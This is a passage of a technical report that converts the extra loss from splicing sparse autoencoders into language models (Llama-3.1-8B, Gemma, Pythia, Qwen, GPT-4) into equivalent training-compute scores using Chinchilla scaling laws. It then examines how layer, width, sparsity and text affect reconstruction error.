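The refit is the better default. It implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants imply about 70. The lower figure agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used and with how they trained Chinchilla. But the refit also has a weakness, because the chart's colour scale limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01 nats.

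The exponent $1/\gamma$ makes the score very sensitive. On the refit constants, raising the reducible loss by 1% costs about 5% of the compute, and raising it by 13% costs half. Doubling it leaves a score of just 2%. A score of 10% corresponds to an increase of 51% in the reducible loss, or 43% on the original constants. (These conversions are also the author's own arithmetic.)

### Why the same damage costs a better model more

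An SAE that raises the loss by 0.1 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by the same proportion in any model, but the equivalent reduction in training compute varies widely between models. The table applies the formula, with the refit constants, to compute-optimal models of four sizes. The figures were calculated for this report.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Reducible loss (nats) | Score if $d = 0.1$ | Splice cost that would score 10% (nats) |
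|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 2.55 | 0.736 | 49% | 0.37 |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.14 | 0.324 | 22% | 0.16 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.96 | 0.143 | 5% | 0.07 |
| $10^{26}$ | 1.88 | 0.063 | 0.5% | 0.03 |

Adding 0.1 nats raises reducible loss by 14% for the smallest of these models and by about 160% for the largest. Going from $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.08 nats, so an SAE that adds 0.1 nats more than cancels the gain from that hundredfold increase in compute.

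A low score for a strong model is therefore not evidence that its SAE is worse than a weaker model's. As language models improve, splicing in an SAE has to add fewer nats of loss to keep the same score. Here the added loss would have to fall tenfold between the smallest model and the largest for the score to stay at 10%. We also can't infer much from a respectable score on a small model about how a frontier model would score with the same added loss.

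Developers pay for the last few hundredths of a nat because they tend to come with better performance on other tasks. This counts against the objection that the scale is unfair to SAEs because those hundredths might consist of trivia. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on a large range of tasks, although both were trained with the same compute, because Chinchilla was closer to the optimal split between parameters and data. By my calculation, the refit law puts Chinchilla's reducible loss at 0.157 nats, so further improvements can lower its loss by at most that much in total.

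### A worked example: Llama-3.1-8B

Delisle and Tan spliced one of their SAEs into the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. The model's loss on WikiText rose by 0.089 nats, from 2.725 to 2.814.

Converting this into compute requires choosing a model to compare with. Conmy's definition requires a model with the same loss, but doesn't specify its size or how much text it should be trained on. This choice would make a moderate difference for a compute-optimal model, but it makes a huge difference for Llama, because Meta trained it on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Llama has roughly 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter instead of the compute-optimal 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers do this deliberately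 because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, even though 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget.

With the refit constants, the scaling law gives Llama a size penalty of 0.173 nats and a data penalty of 0.032 nats, which add up to a reducible loss of 0.205 nats. The table shows the scores the author calculated under four conventions.

| Convention | Score, refit constants | Score, original constants |
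|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal model against compute-optimal model | 13% | 14% |
| Same size, fewer tokens | 2.5% | 6% |
| Same tokens, fewer parameters | 30% | 30% |
| Compute-optimal model against the compute actually spent | 2.4% | 6% |

The formula derived above compares two compute-optimal models. The one with Llama's original loss would have about 34 billion parameters and train on about 645 billion tokens. The one with the spliced loss would have about 12 billion parameters, train on about 240 billion tokens, and take 13% as much compute.

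A model the same size as Llama, with 8 billion parameters, would reach the spliced loss after about 380 billion tokens, or 2.5% of Llama's training. The score is this low because Llama's data penalty was already so small that adding 0.089 nats nearly quadruples it. Under the scaling law, the last 97% of the training tokens lowered the loss by only 0.089 nats.

A smaller model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 billion parameters to match the spliced model's loss, which gives a score of 30%. Llama's size penalty is much larger than its data penalty, so adding 0.089 nats to it is a smaller proportional increase.

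One convention divides the compute a compute-optimal model would need to reach the spliced loss by the compute actually spent on training. For Llama, this is $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP out of about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$, or about 2.4%. Most of the shortfall from 100% is not due to the SAE. The untouched Llama would score only 18%, since a compute-optimal model could match its loss with that share of the compute.

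Comparing compute-optimal models is the most useful convention for judging an SAE, because a perfect reconstruction then scores 100% however the developer trained the model. It is also the least sensitive to the choice of constants, apart from the version with fewer parameters. However, its score is no longer a share of the compute Meta actually used. The last convention better fits the literal wording of the compute scale, and anyone who reports a score for an over-trained model needs to say which of these two conventions they mean.

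The reducible loss itself is a more serious source of uncertainty. The 0.205 nats come from a law fitted to the training text and tokeniser that Hoffmann and colleagues used. For Llama, that law predicts a total loss of 2.02 nats, but the measured loss on WikiText was 2.73. Some difference is expected, because WikiText is different text and Delisle and Tan cut each passage off at 128 tokens, which leaves the model little context. The tokeniser also affects the loss, because dividing text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict.

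The true reducible loss on this text could be well above 0.205 nats. Subtracting the law's floor of 1.82 from the measured loss gives 0.91 nats, which would raise the score from 13% to 59%. That estimate is almost certainly too generous, because even an ideal predictor does worse with less context, so short passages raise the floor as well as the loss.

The Pythia models offer a rough check. EleutherAI trained the 1.4-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter versions on the same text, so only the size penalty should differ. The refit law predicts a difference of 0.135 nats between them. Delisle and Tan measured 0.223 on the WikiText passages, about 1.65 times as large. If Llama's reducible loss on WikiText is larger than the law's by the same factor, its score doubles to about 27% (author's arithmetic). One pair of models from another family is weak evidence for a correction, but it suggests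 that the public constants understate the score here.

### Checking the GPT-4 result

We can check the GPT-4 results differently, because Gao and colleagues report both loss recovered and the compute score. We can use each to estimate how much splicing in the autoencoder raises GPT-4's loss, and the two estimates should agree. All the estimates below are this report's own calculations.

Loss recovered was 98.2%, so splicing in the autoencoder raised the loss by 1.8% of the increase under zero ablation. If zeroing the residual stream makes GPT-4 assign equal probability to roughly 100,000 tokens, its loss becomes 11.5 nats. The unmodified model's loss on 64-token texts might be 2 to 3 nats. Zero ablation would then raise the loss by 8.5 to 9.5 nats, and splicing would raise it by 1.8% of that, or 0.15 to 0.17 nats.

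The compute score suggests a much smaller increase in loss. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but if it was $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, then under the public scaling laws a model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss 0.042 nats higher (refit constants) or 0.056 nats higher (original constants). Other plausible values for GPT-4's compute give similar increases, from 0.048 to 0.062 nats for $10^{25}$ FLOP and from 0.032 to 0.043 nats for $10^{26}$ FLOP.

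The two estimates differ by a factor of about three, and the exponent makes the difference in compute far larger. If splicing raised the loss by 0.16 nats, GPT-4 would score only 0.2% with the refit constants and 0.6% with the original ones, instead of the reported 10%.

Zero ablation may have done less damage than uniform guessing would, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It would lower the first estimate, but the gap would close completely only if zeroing the residual stream raised the loss by just 2.4 to 3.1 nats, which fits poorly with the team's remark that zeroing causes very high loss. In the Gemma and Pythia models discussed earlier, zeroing the residual stream nearly always produced a loss at least as high as uniform guessing, and in some layers far higher. If zeroing produced a higher loss than uniform guessing in GPT-4, the gap would be wider.

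More likely, the public scaling laws describe GPT-4 badly. For a loss increase of 0.16 nats from splicing to correspond to 10% of GPT-4's training compute, the model's reducible loss on the evaluation text would have to be 0.32 to 0.37 nats. The refit law gives 0.084 nats for a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and reaches 0.32 only for models trained with about $10^{22}$. But OpenAI used its own data, tokeniser and training methods, and any of them could change how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss. The Pythia comparison shows that such differences can be considerable, but applying the same factor of 1.65 to GPT-4 would raise the loss increase that corresponds to 10% to only 0.07 to 0.09 nats, about half of the 0.16 needed.

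The choice of comparison model could account for some of the rest. The team may have compared the spliced model with a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through GPT-4's own training, before the learning rate had come down, but this is unclear. Hoffmann and colleagues found that such checkpoints have higher losses than models whose training schedule was planned to end at that point. A checkpoint would therefore be easier to match than a finished model with the same compute, and the score would be higher. Comparing with a smaller model trained on the same tokens would also raise the score, but not enough, because a loss increase of 0.16 nats from splicing would still score only about 1% on the refit constants.

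The 64-token texts add another unknown. A model with little context has a higher loss, but this alone doesn't change the score. The effect on the score depends on whether extra compute lowers the loss more or less on short texts than on long ones. The short texts help explain the discrepancy if the reduction is larger on them, and make it harder to explain if the reduction is smaller. Either way, the comparison models' losses would have to be measured on texts of the same length, because comparing GPT-4's spliced loss on 64-token texts with another model's loss on long ones would make the SAE look much worse than it is.

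A score calculated from a public scaling law is not equivalent to one measured within a model's own family. If the GPT-4 discrepancy is typical, calculated scores are too low, possibly by a factor of ten or more for very large models. This does not cast doubt on OpenAI's 10% measurement, because OpenAI had access to the right models and text.

### Where the scale becomes unreliable

Uncertainty in the floor $E$ matters most for the best models. The floor's standard error in the refit is 0.03 nats, which is small next to a reducible loss of 0.7 nats but large next to one of 0.08. If splicing adds 0.05 nats to the loss of a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the score is 7% with the refit's floor, 13% if the floor is 0.03 nats lower and 2% if it is 0.03 nats higher (author's own arithmetic, keeping the total loss and the exponent fixed). For Llama-3.1-8B, the same shift in the floor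 moves the score only between 10% and 16%. The floors in the two published fits differ by 0.12 nats, which is more than splicing adds to Llama's loss. The two fits still agree on Llama's score because the original fit's larger exponent offsets the difference, but their scores diverge for stronger models. With $d = 0.1$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, the refit gives 0.5% and the original constants give 1.2%.

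Both examples also rely on extrapolation. The training runs behind the law stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on 30 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found a curvature in their own results that a single exponent can't capture, with the smallest models leading to different projections from the larger ones, and left it for future work. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised law and compares its accuracy with that of the Chinchilla form on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the Chinchilla form's error was about three times as large for distant extrapolations as for interpolations (2.46 against 0.77 on the paper's scale). The revised law was clearly better at interpolation but only slightly better at distant extrapolation, with an error of 2.32, so replacing the equation won't necessarily solve the problem.

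Using a family of models of different sizes avoids much of this. If the models share a tokeniser and training data, a researcher can measure each model's loss on the evaluation text, find the two models whose losses lie on either side of the spliced loss, and interpolate between the amounts of compute used to train them. This requires no estimate of the floor and no law fitted to other text, but it does require a suitable family, with every model trained to a comparable standard. If the developer trained all of them on the same number of tokens, as EleutherAI did with Pythia, the score is the compute share of a model with fewer parameters trained on the same amount of data. For Llama, this kind of score was more than twice the compute-optimal score.

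A small model and a spliced large one can also have the same average loss but make different mistakes. The small model may lack a piece of knowledge entirely, while the spliced model still has all its later layers intact and may fail only on tokens where the SAE dropped something important. A score of 10% means that a model trained with 10% of the original's compute would reach the same average loss. It doesn't mean that the SAE has captured a tenth of the original model's knowledge, or that the spliced model can do a tenth of the original's tasks.

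## What scores have been reported, and are most of them near zero?

Few researchers have reported scores on the compute scale, so most have to be calculated from the published increase in loss when an SAE is spliced into the model. For SAEs on the residual stream of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the scores range from below 1% to about 16%. Scores for smaller models are higher, up to about 41%. These scores are based on comparisons between compute-optimal models, and using a different convention moves many of them across 10%.

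### Bushnaq's estimate

The claim that most scores are near zero comes from the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, who made it after Gao and colleagues published their GPT-4 result in June 2024. He wrote that splicing a state-of-the-art SAE into the residual stream usually makes a language model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The best reported score he knew of was the 0.1 for GPT-4. He guessed that most SAEs score between 0.01 and 0.1, or worse, and said he would be quite surprised if anyone had reached 0.5, except on a model so small and weak that it had little performance to lose.

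Only the GPT-4 score was measured directly. Bushnaq extrapolated the rest from the Chinchilla law, using compute-optimal models for comparison. He found most papers' results hard to convert because papers don't always give the losses behind a loss-recovered percentage, so he couldn't rule out that some SAE did much better. He also suggested a second scale, the number of parameters that a model trained on the same number of tokens would need to match the spliced loss.

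EleutherAI, the research group that trained the Pythia models, later ran into the same difficulty. It spliced an SAE with about 131,000 latents into layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the loss on 100 sequences of 64 tokens. The team expected the spliced model's loss to correspond to significantly less training compute, but could not say how much less because it had no loss curves for Gemma.

### Splice costs for nine models

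Delisle and Tan report how much splicing in an SAE raised the loss of nine models, which allows a broader test. They used the small middle-layer SAEs described earlier, which have 64 active latents and are four times as wide as the residual stream. The SAEs were trained on only five million tokens of WikiText. Delisle and Tan spliced one SAE into each model and measured the loss on 256 held-out passages, or about 18,000 predictions per model. The increase ranged from 0.080 nats (Gemma-2-9B) to 0.238 nats (Pythia-6.9B).

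The table shows eight of the nine loss increases converted into compute. The conversions use the refit constants and compare compute-optimal models with each other. GPT-2 small is missing because OpenAI did not publish how many tokens it trained the model on. The reducible losses come from the scaling law and the developers' published parameter and token counts. All conversions in this section are this report's own calculations.

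| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Reducible loss (nats) | Splice cost (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.176 | 41% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.159 | 36% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.108 | 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 0.32 | 0.089 | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.20 | 0.089 | 13% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18 | 0.21 | 0.115 | 8% |
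| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.238 | 4% |

Only two of the eight scores fall in Bushnaq's range of 0.01 to 0.1. The other six are higher, although these SAEs are small and Delisle and Tan trained them on very little text.

Much of the difference between the models' scores comes from differences in their reducible loss. Splicing raises the loss of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B by almost the same amount, but Llama has less reducible loss, so its score is half as high. Splicing raises Pythia-70M's loss by twice as much as Llama's, but Pythia's score is still three times Llama's.

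Pythia-6.9B is the exception. It is a weaker model than Llama and has more reducible loss, yet it has the lowest score in the table because splicing in its SAE raises the loss more than twice as much as for any other model with over two billion parameters. The score therefore depends on the SAE as well as the model's strength, and one SAE per model is too few to separate the two effects properly.

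Using the original constants instead of the other published set changes no score by more than three percentage points. Google trained both Gemma 2 models in the table by distillation, which means they learned to imitate a larger model's predictions. The Chinchilla law is based on training runs that used ordinary next-token prediction, so it fits the Gemma models less well, and their scores are less certain than the others.

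### How the convention changes the result

The same splice costs give very different scores under the other conventions:

| Model | Same tokens, fewer parameters | Same size, fewer tokens | Compute-optimal model against compute actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Pythia-160M | 54% | 11% | 8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 43% | 19% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43% | 10% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 5% | 5% |
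| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 24% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9% | 6% | 4% |

In the last column, seven of the eight scores lie between 1% and 10%, as Bushnaq guessed. But as with Llama, much of the shortfall does not come from the SAEs, because even a perfect reconstruction of Pythia-70M's activations would score only about 12% in this column.

Bushnaq's second scale, which corresponds to the first column, gives much higher scores. Only Pythia-6.9B scores below 10% on it, and two models exceed 50%. Those two are the smallest, and he would presumably exempt them.

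His wording is somewhat ambiguous because he referred both to the original model's compute, which suggests the last column, and to scaling curves at optimal compute, which suggests the previous table. The two agree for a model trained close to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, such as Pythia-6.9B, but they differ by a factor of more than six for Qwen-2.5-7B, which Alibaba trained on about 2,400 tokens per parameter.

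Accounting for reducible loss could change the scores even more. If the correction factor of 1.65 from the earlier Pythia comparison applied to every model in the table, the eight compute-optimal scores would range from 12% for Pythia-6.9B to 58% for Pythia-70M, with Llama at 27% and Qwen at 19%. The factor may not apply to Llama or Qwen, but it shows that a fairly small correction would put most of these SAEs well above Bushnaq's range.

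### Scores from the Pythia family itself

We don't need the scaling law for the Pythia models. EleutherAI trained them on the same number of tokens, and Delisle and Tan measured the loss of four of them on the same passages, so we can compare a spliced model's loss directly with the losses of smaller Pythia models.

Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205 nats with its SAE spliced in. The unmodified Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.190, so a Pythia model with slightly fewer than 1.4 billion parameters would match the spliced model. Training compute is proportional to parameters when the number of tokens is fixed, so the score is about 19%. The public law gives 9% under the same convention.

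Pythia-1.4B's score is harder to estimate because the next smaller model in the comparison, Pythia-160M, is much smaller. Pythia-1.4B's spliced loss of 3.298 nats lies between its own original loss and Pythia-160M's 3.953 nats. If each doubling of model size lowers the loss by less than the previous doubling, the score must be between about 46% and 74%, compared with 43% from the public law. The same reasoning puts Pythia-160M's score between 64% and 80%, but this range is less reliable because the 70-million-parameter model below it was trained on a deduplicated version of the training text.

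These three values are as close to direct measurements as the published losses allow, and all are higher than the law suggests. EleutherAI has also released Pythia models with 410 million and one billion parameters, and measuring their loss on the same passages could narrow the range for Pythia-1.4B considerably.

Another direct test would be to match the spliced loss to an earlier point in the same model's training. This would need no new training, because EleutherAI publishes checkpoints from throughout each Pythia run. Under this "same size, fewer tokens" convention, the public law gives 6% for Pythia-6.9B and 19% for Pythia-1.4B. The real figures would probably be higher, because the law's estimates of the other Pythia scores were too low and an unfinished checkpoint is easier to match than a finished model.

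### Llama Scope

Larger SAEs trained on broader text have done worse than those of Delisle and Tan. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, covering every layer, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. They tested the SAEs on 50 million held-out tokens from SlimPajama, a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources. At layer 15, in the middle of the model, splicing in the wider residual-stream SAE raised the loss by 0.162 nats.

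That corresponds to a compute-optimal score of about 4%. The score would be 15% if the comparison model had fewer parameters but the same number of training tokens, and 0.7% if it were measured against the compute Meta actually used. The SAE that Delisle and Tan trained for a neighbouring layer of the same model scores 13% and has an eighth as many latents.

The difference is probably due mostly to the text used. Delisle and Tan trained and tested their SAE on Wikipedia passages, so it had to represent only what Llama does with encyclopaedia articles. He et al. trained theirs on many kinds of text and used documents of up to 1,024 tokens instead of 128. Their SAE also had fewer active latents, about 50 compared with 64. When Delisle and Tan ran public Llama Scope SAEs on WikiText, the wide one at layer 16 left 32% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, compared with 26%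 for their own SAE.

The Llama Scope figure is better evidence of how well SAEs do on text in general, because the evaluation used thousands of times as many tokens and the text is closer to the mixture on which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law. The Wikipedia scores in the first table are therefore probably too high, which partly offsets the public constants' tendency to understate scores.

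When He and colleagues spliced the same SAE into the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on about 4,000 conversations rose by only 0.090 nats. They caution that this doesn't make the SAE better suited to the chat model, since the task may be more robust to errors. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in an SAE sometimes lowered the loss on users' messages. Their explanation is that developers don't train chat models to predict what users write, so those predictions are poor to begin with. It doesn't make sense to convert either result into a share of pretraining compute.

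### Where in the model the SAE goes

Where the autoencoder is inserted in the model affects the score more than anything else. The scores below are converted from the increases in loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured when they spliced autoencoders into layer 20 of Gemma-7B. Google trained Gemma-7B on about six trillion tokens, and the scaling law gives it a reducible loss of 0.21 nats.

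| Site at layer 20 | Score with the SAE | Score with the activation set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.4% | effectively 0% |
| MLP output | 56% | 5% |
| Attention output | 92% | 48% |

An SAE on a single attention output can thus score 92% on a model with more than eight billion parameters. Bushnaq's claim was about the residual stream, so this result does not refute it. The score is also not very impressive, because deleting that attention output would still score 48%. The model has many other attention layers, and this one matters little to its predictions on that text.

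The residual-stream SAE, despite its 197,000 latents, scores below even the bottom of Bushnaq's range.

Both Gemma Scope collections show the same ordering. He et al. report the opposite for Llama Scope, where SAEs on the residual stream generally did better on sparsity, explained variance and added loss. They suspect that some features are spread over the outputs of several layers, so each output contains only a faint part of them that resembles noise. That could well make an attention or MLP output harder to reconstruct, but it doesn't explain why an error in one small term of the residual stream should harm predictions more than an error in the whole sum, and the Gemma-7B losses strongly suggest the opposite. The disagreement may reflect a real difference between the models, but three separate evaluations support the Gemma result.

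Depth also matters. The Llama Scope plots for residual-stream SAEs at three layers cover these approximate ranges, which include both widths and two training methods:

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B (of 32) | Splice cost (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 13% to 2% |
| 15 | 0.16 to 0.28 | 4% to 0.8% |
| 23 | 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.6% to 0.07% |

About three quarters of the way through the model, none of the plotted SAEs reaches 1%. Even if the reducible loss were 1.65 times as large as the law implies, the best would score only about 3%.

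Delisle and Tan found a similar drop in Pythia-1.4B. In a separate experiment, the loss with the SAE spliced in was 3.25 nats at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23, the last layer. If the layer 12 SAE does not improve the model, the last-layer SAE raises the loss by at least 0.44 nats, and its score is at most about 2%, compared with 30% at layer 12.

A score from one layer therefore can't represent a whole model. The first table in this section covers only middle layers, so it gives little evidence about later ones, where researchers may want to look for features that are close to influencing the output. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 was also trained on a late layer, five sixths of the way through the model, so its 10% is more impressive than it looks next to the 13% for the middle of Llama.

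### Width and sparsity

SAEs reconstruct better when they are wider or have more active latents. Lieberum et al. and McDougall et al. plot this for added loss, and Delisle and Tan give exact reconstruction errors for public SAEs on WikiText. These results can't be converted into compute, but they show which of the two changes has more effect. The comparison only works within each collection of SAEs, because the collections leave out different tokens.

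| Collection, model and layer | Width | L0 | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 16,000 | 35 | 24.9% |
| | 16,000 | 127 | 18.1% |
| | 128,000 | 58 | 17.5% |
| | 128,000 | 110 | 14.6% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 16,000 | 21 | 16.6% |
| | 16,000 | 61 | 12.4% |
| | 64,000 | 21 | 15.4% |
| | 64,000 | 60 | 11.3% |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 32,000 | 32 | 37.1% |
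| | 128,000 | 35 | 31.8% |
| Qwen Scope, Qwen3-8B, layer 18, extreme activations excluded | 64,000 | 50 | 32.9% |
| | 64,000 | 100 | 27.7% |

In Gemma-3-1B, tripling the number of active latents removes about a quarter of the error, while quadrupling the total number of latents removes less than a tenth. In Gemma-2-9B, an SAE with eight times as many latents needs fewer than half as many active ones to reach the same error.

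Using more latents probably raises the compute score only modestly. If the loss added by splicing in Llama Scope's autoencoders changed in proportion to their reconstruction error, going from 32,000 to 128,000 latents would raise the mid-layer score from about 2.6% to 3.8%. Both scores are in the lower half of Bushnaq's range. Proportionality is only a rough assumption, since errors of the same size can increase the loss by very different amounts.

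Allowing more active latents helps by a similar amount but undermines the purpose of an SAE, because the explanation of each token becomes longer. The returns also diminish, since most of the SAE's contribution to the prediction comes from a few strong latents. When EleutherAI kept only the strongest 20% of the active latents in its SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the KL divergence from the original model stayed within the same order of magnitude as with all of them.

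### The text and the tokens

SAEs also do better on some kinds of text than others. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on several parts of the Pile, a large public training set. Splicing added the least loss on a collection of mathematics exercises, possibly because they are formulaic. It added the most on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, which they attribute to having trained the SAEs on mostly English text. A single score therefore averages over kinds of text that an SAE may handle well or badly.

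Text length also affects the scores. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error at the residual stream started close to zero, rose steeply over the first few tokens and then rose more slowly. The added loss was noisier but seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens. Tests on short passages, such as the 64 tokens used for GPT-4 or the 128 used by Delisle and Tan, contain a larger share of these early, easier positions. In tests by He and colleagues, the error of their Llama SAEs was only 12% higher at the end of 8,192-token documents than on the 1,024-token documents used in training.

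Tokens with extreme activations can make a score very low on their own. The Qwen Scope SAEs, whose training left out extreme activations, reconstruct those activations very badly. Over all tokens, their error at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B is larger than the error from always predicting the mean. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs without extreme activations, for Qwen-2.5-7B. When they spliced these in at every token, the loss was 0.36 nats higher than with their standard SAEs. That increase alone would push the score below 0.4%. It is sensible to leave extreme activations untouched when using such an SAE, but a paper that reports the resulting score needs to state that rule.

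### Which parts of the estimate hold

Bushnaq's guess about most SAEs fits the large models reasonably well. With the public constants and compute-optimal comparisons, Llama Scope's wide SAE scores 4% in the middle of the model, and its late-layer SAEs score below 1%. The wide SAE for Gemma-7B also scores below 1%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters score 4% to 16%, but on easier text. The guess fits small models badly, because SAEs for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters score between 26% and 41% at the middle layers.

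Compute scores for the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B can fairly be called near zero. They are at most a few per cent under any reasonable convention or correction, except the generous one that only reduces the parameter count. "Near zero" is too broad for the middle layers, where the published increases in loss from splicing in an SAE give scores from about 0.1% to 30%, depending on the SAE and the convention. Uncertainty about the reducible loss makes these scores less certain still.

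The 0.1 for GPT-4 is no longer the highest score on record if calculated scores count, because six of the eight models in the first table exceed it. But all six are far weaker than GPT-4 and can lose more nats for the same score, so their SAEs are not necessarily better.

Bushnaq's doubts about reaching 0.5 have held up best. No residual-stream SAE considered here reaches 0.5 on the compute-optimal scale with the public constants. Pythia-1.4B might reach it when compared with smaller Pythia models, but that is the most generous convention, and the model is small by current standards. Llama-3.1-8B would score at least 0.5 only if splicing in an SAE raised its loss by about 0.027 nats or less. Delisle and Tan's SAE adds more than three times that much, and Llama Scope's adds six times as much.

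## What do the reconstructions leave out?

SAEs leave out features that are too rare to get a latent of their own. They also drop part of any activation that combines more features than the SAE can use at once. SAEs with more latents recover some of what is lost, but in the middle layers that researchers have studied most closely, a large part of the error stays about the same size however many they have, for unknown reasons. SAE errors also disturb a model's predictions more than random noise of the same size does, because they lie in directions that the model uses.

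### How the error falls with width

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths on GPT-4, continuing each run until the reconstruction had almost stopped improving, and fitted an equation to the results. If the dictionary has $n$ latents and $k$ of them are active on each token, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term is a power law in width, so multiplying the number of latents by a fixed factor always divides it by a fixed factor. The second term does not contain $n$, so extra latents do nothing to reduce it. The equation gives these percentages of variance unexplained:

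| Latents in the dictionary | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The team's SAE with 16 million latents had not converged, so they left it out of the series.

Halving the first term takes a dictionary with about 70 times as many latents when 32 are active, and about 23 times as many when 128 are active. Wider SAEs also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs about six times as much text. Increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowers the second term by only 11%.

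Gao and colleagues added the constant term because it made the equation fit much better, so it is not a proven limit. They initially expected no such term, because an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation. They hypothesize that some parts of activations have less structure than others, and that SAEs learn the less structured parts more slowly.

To test the extreme case, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, as many as GPT-2 small's activations have. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 small itself. Halving the error therefore takes about 33 million times as many latents for the Gaussian vectors, compared with about 14 times as many for GPT-2 small. The error due to noise in the activations would look constant over any range of widths that anyone could train, even if it were still falling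 very slightly.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, with $k$ fixed at 32. Larger models needed more latents for the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the SAE became wider. One possible reason is that a larger model combines more features on each token, so 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. An SAE for a stronger model already has to degrade the model less to reach the same compute score, and its reconstructions are also less accurate at a given width.

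### Rare features and crowded tokens

Training an SAE to minimize squared error does little to make it learn rare features. Suppose a feature appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $a$, in a direction that no other feature shares. Leaving it out adds about $pa^2$ to the average squared error. A feature of strength 1 that appears on one token in a hundred adds 0.01, while one that appears on one token in a million adds 0.000001. An SAE with a limited dictionary can therefore reduce its error far more by learning the common feature. Leaving out the rare feature hardly changes the average error, even though the reconstructions lose it completely on the tokens where it appears.

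*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites work at Anthropic on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, which found that how often such a concept occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. It also cites a finding by Bussmann and colleagues that wider SAEs use only some of their additional latents for new features, and that the rest are more specific versions of latents in smaller SAEs.

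An SAE can also omit a feature that is in its dictionary. If a TopK SAE activates 32 latents per token and a token's activation combines 50 features, the SAE leaves out at least 18 of them, unless one latent covers several. On a token with ten features, it still activates 32 latents. Gao and colleagues consider using the same number for every token probably suboptimal and would prefer to fix only the average. JumpReLU SAEs already let the number vary between tokens, but their sparsity penalty still limits the average.

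Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, and that this also corrupts the features the SAE does learn. They generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could check whether an SAE had found the right ones. Their smallest example had five features, each active on 40% of inputs, or two per input on average. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four.

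An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training mixed part of the shared companion's direction into each of the other four features' latents. This lowers the squared error because the SAE often can't activate a separate latent for the companion, but can still reconstruct some of it with latents that are already active. When they made the companion *less* likely to appear with the other features, the four latents contained a negative amount of its direction.

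A larger example had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features as its dictionary had an error of 4.88. If this also happens in language models, then at low L0, plots of reconstruction quality against L0 can favour SAEs whose latents are further from what the model represents.

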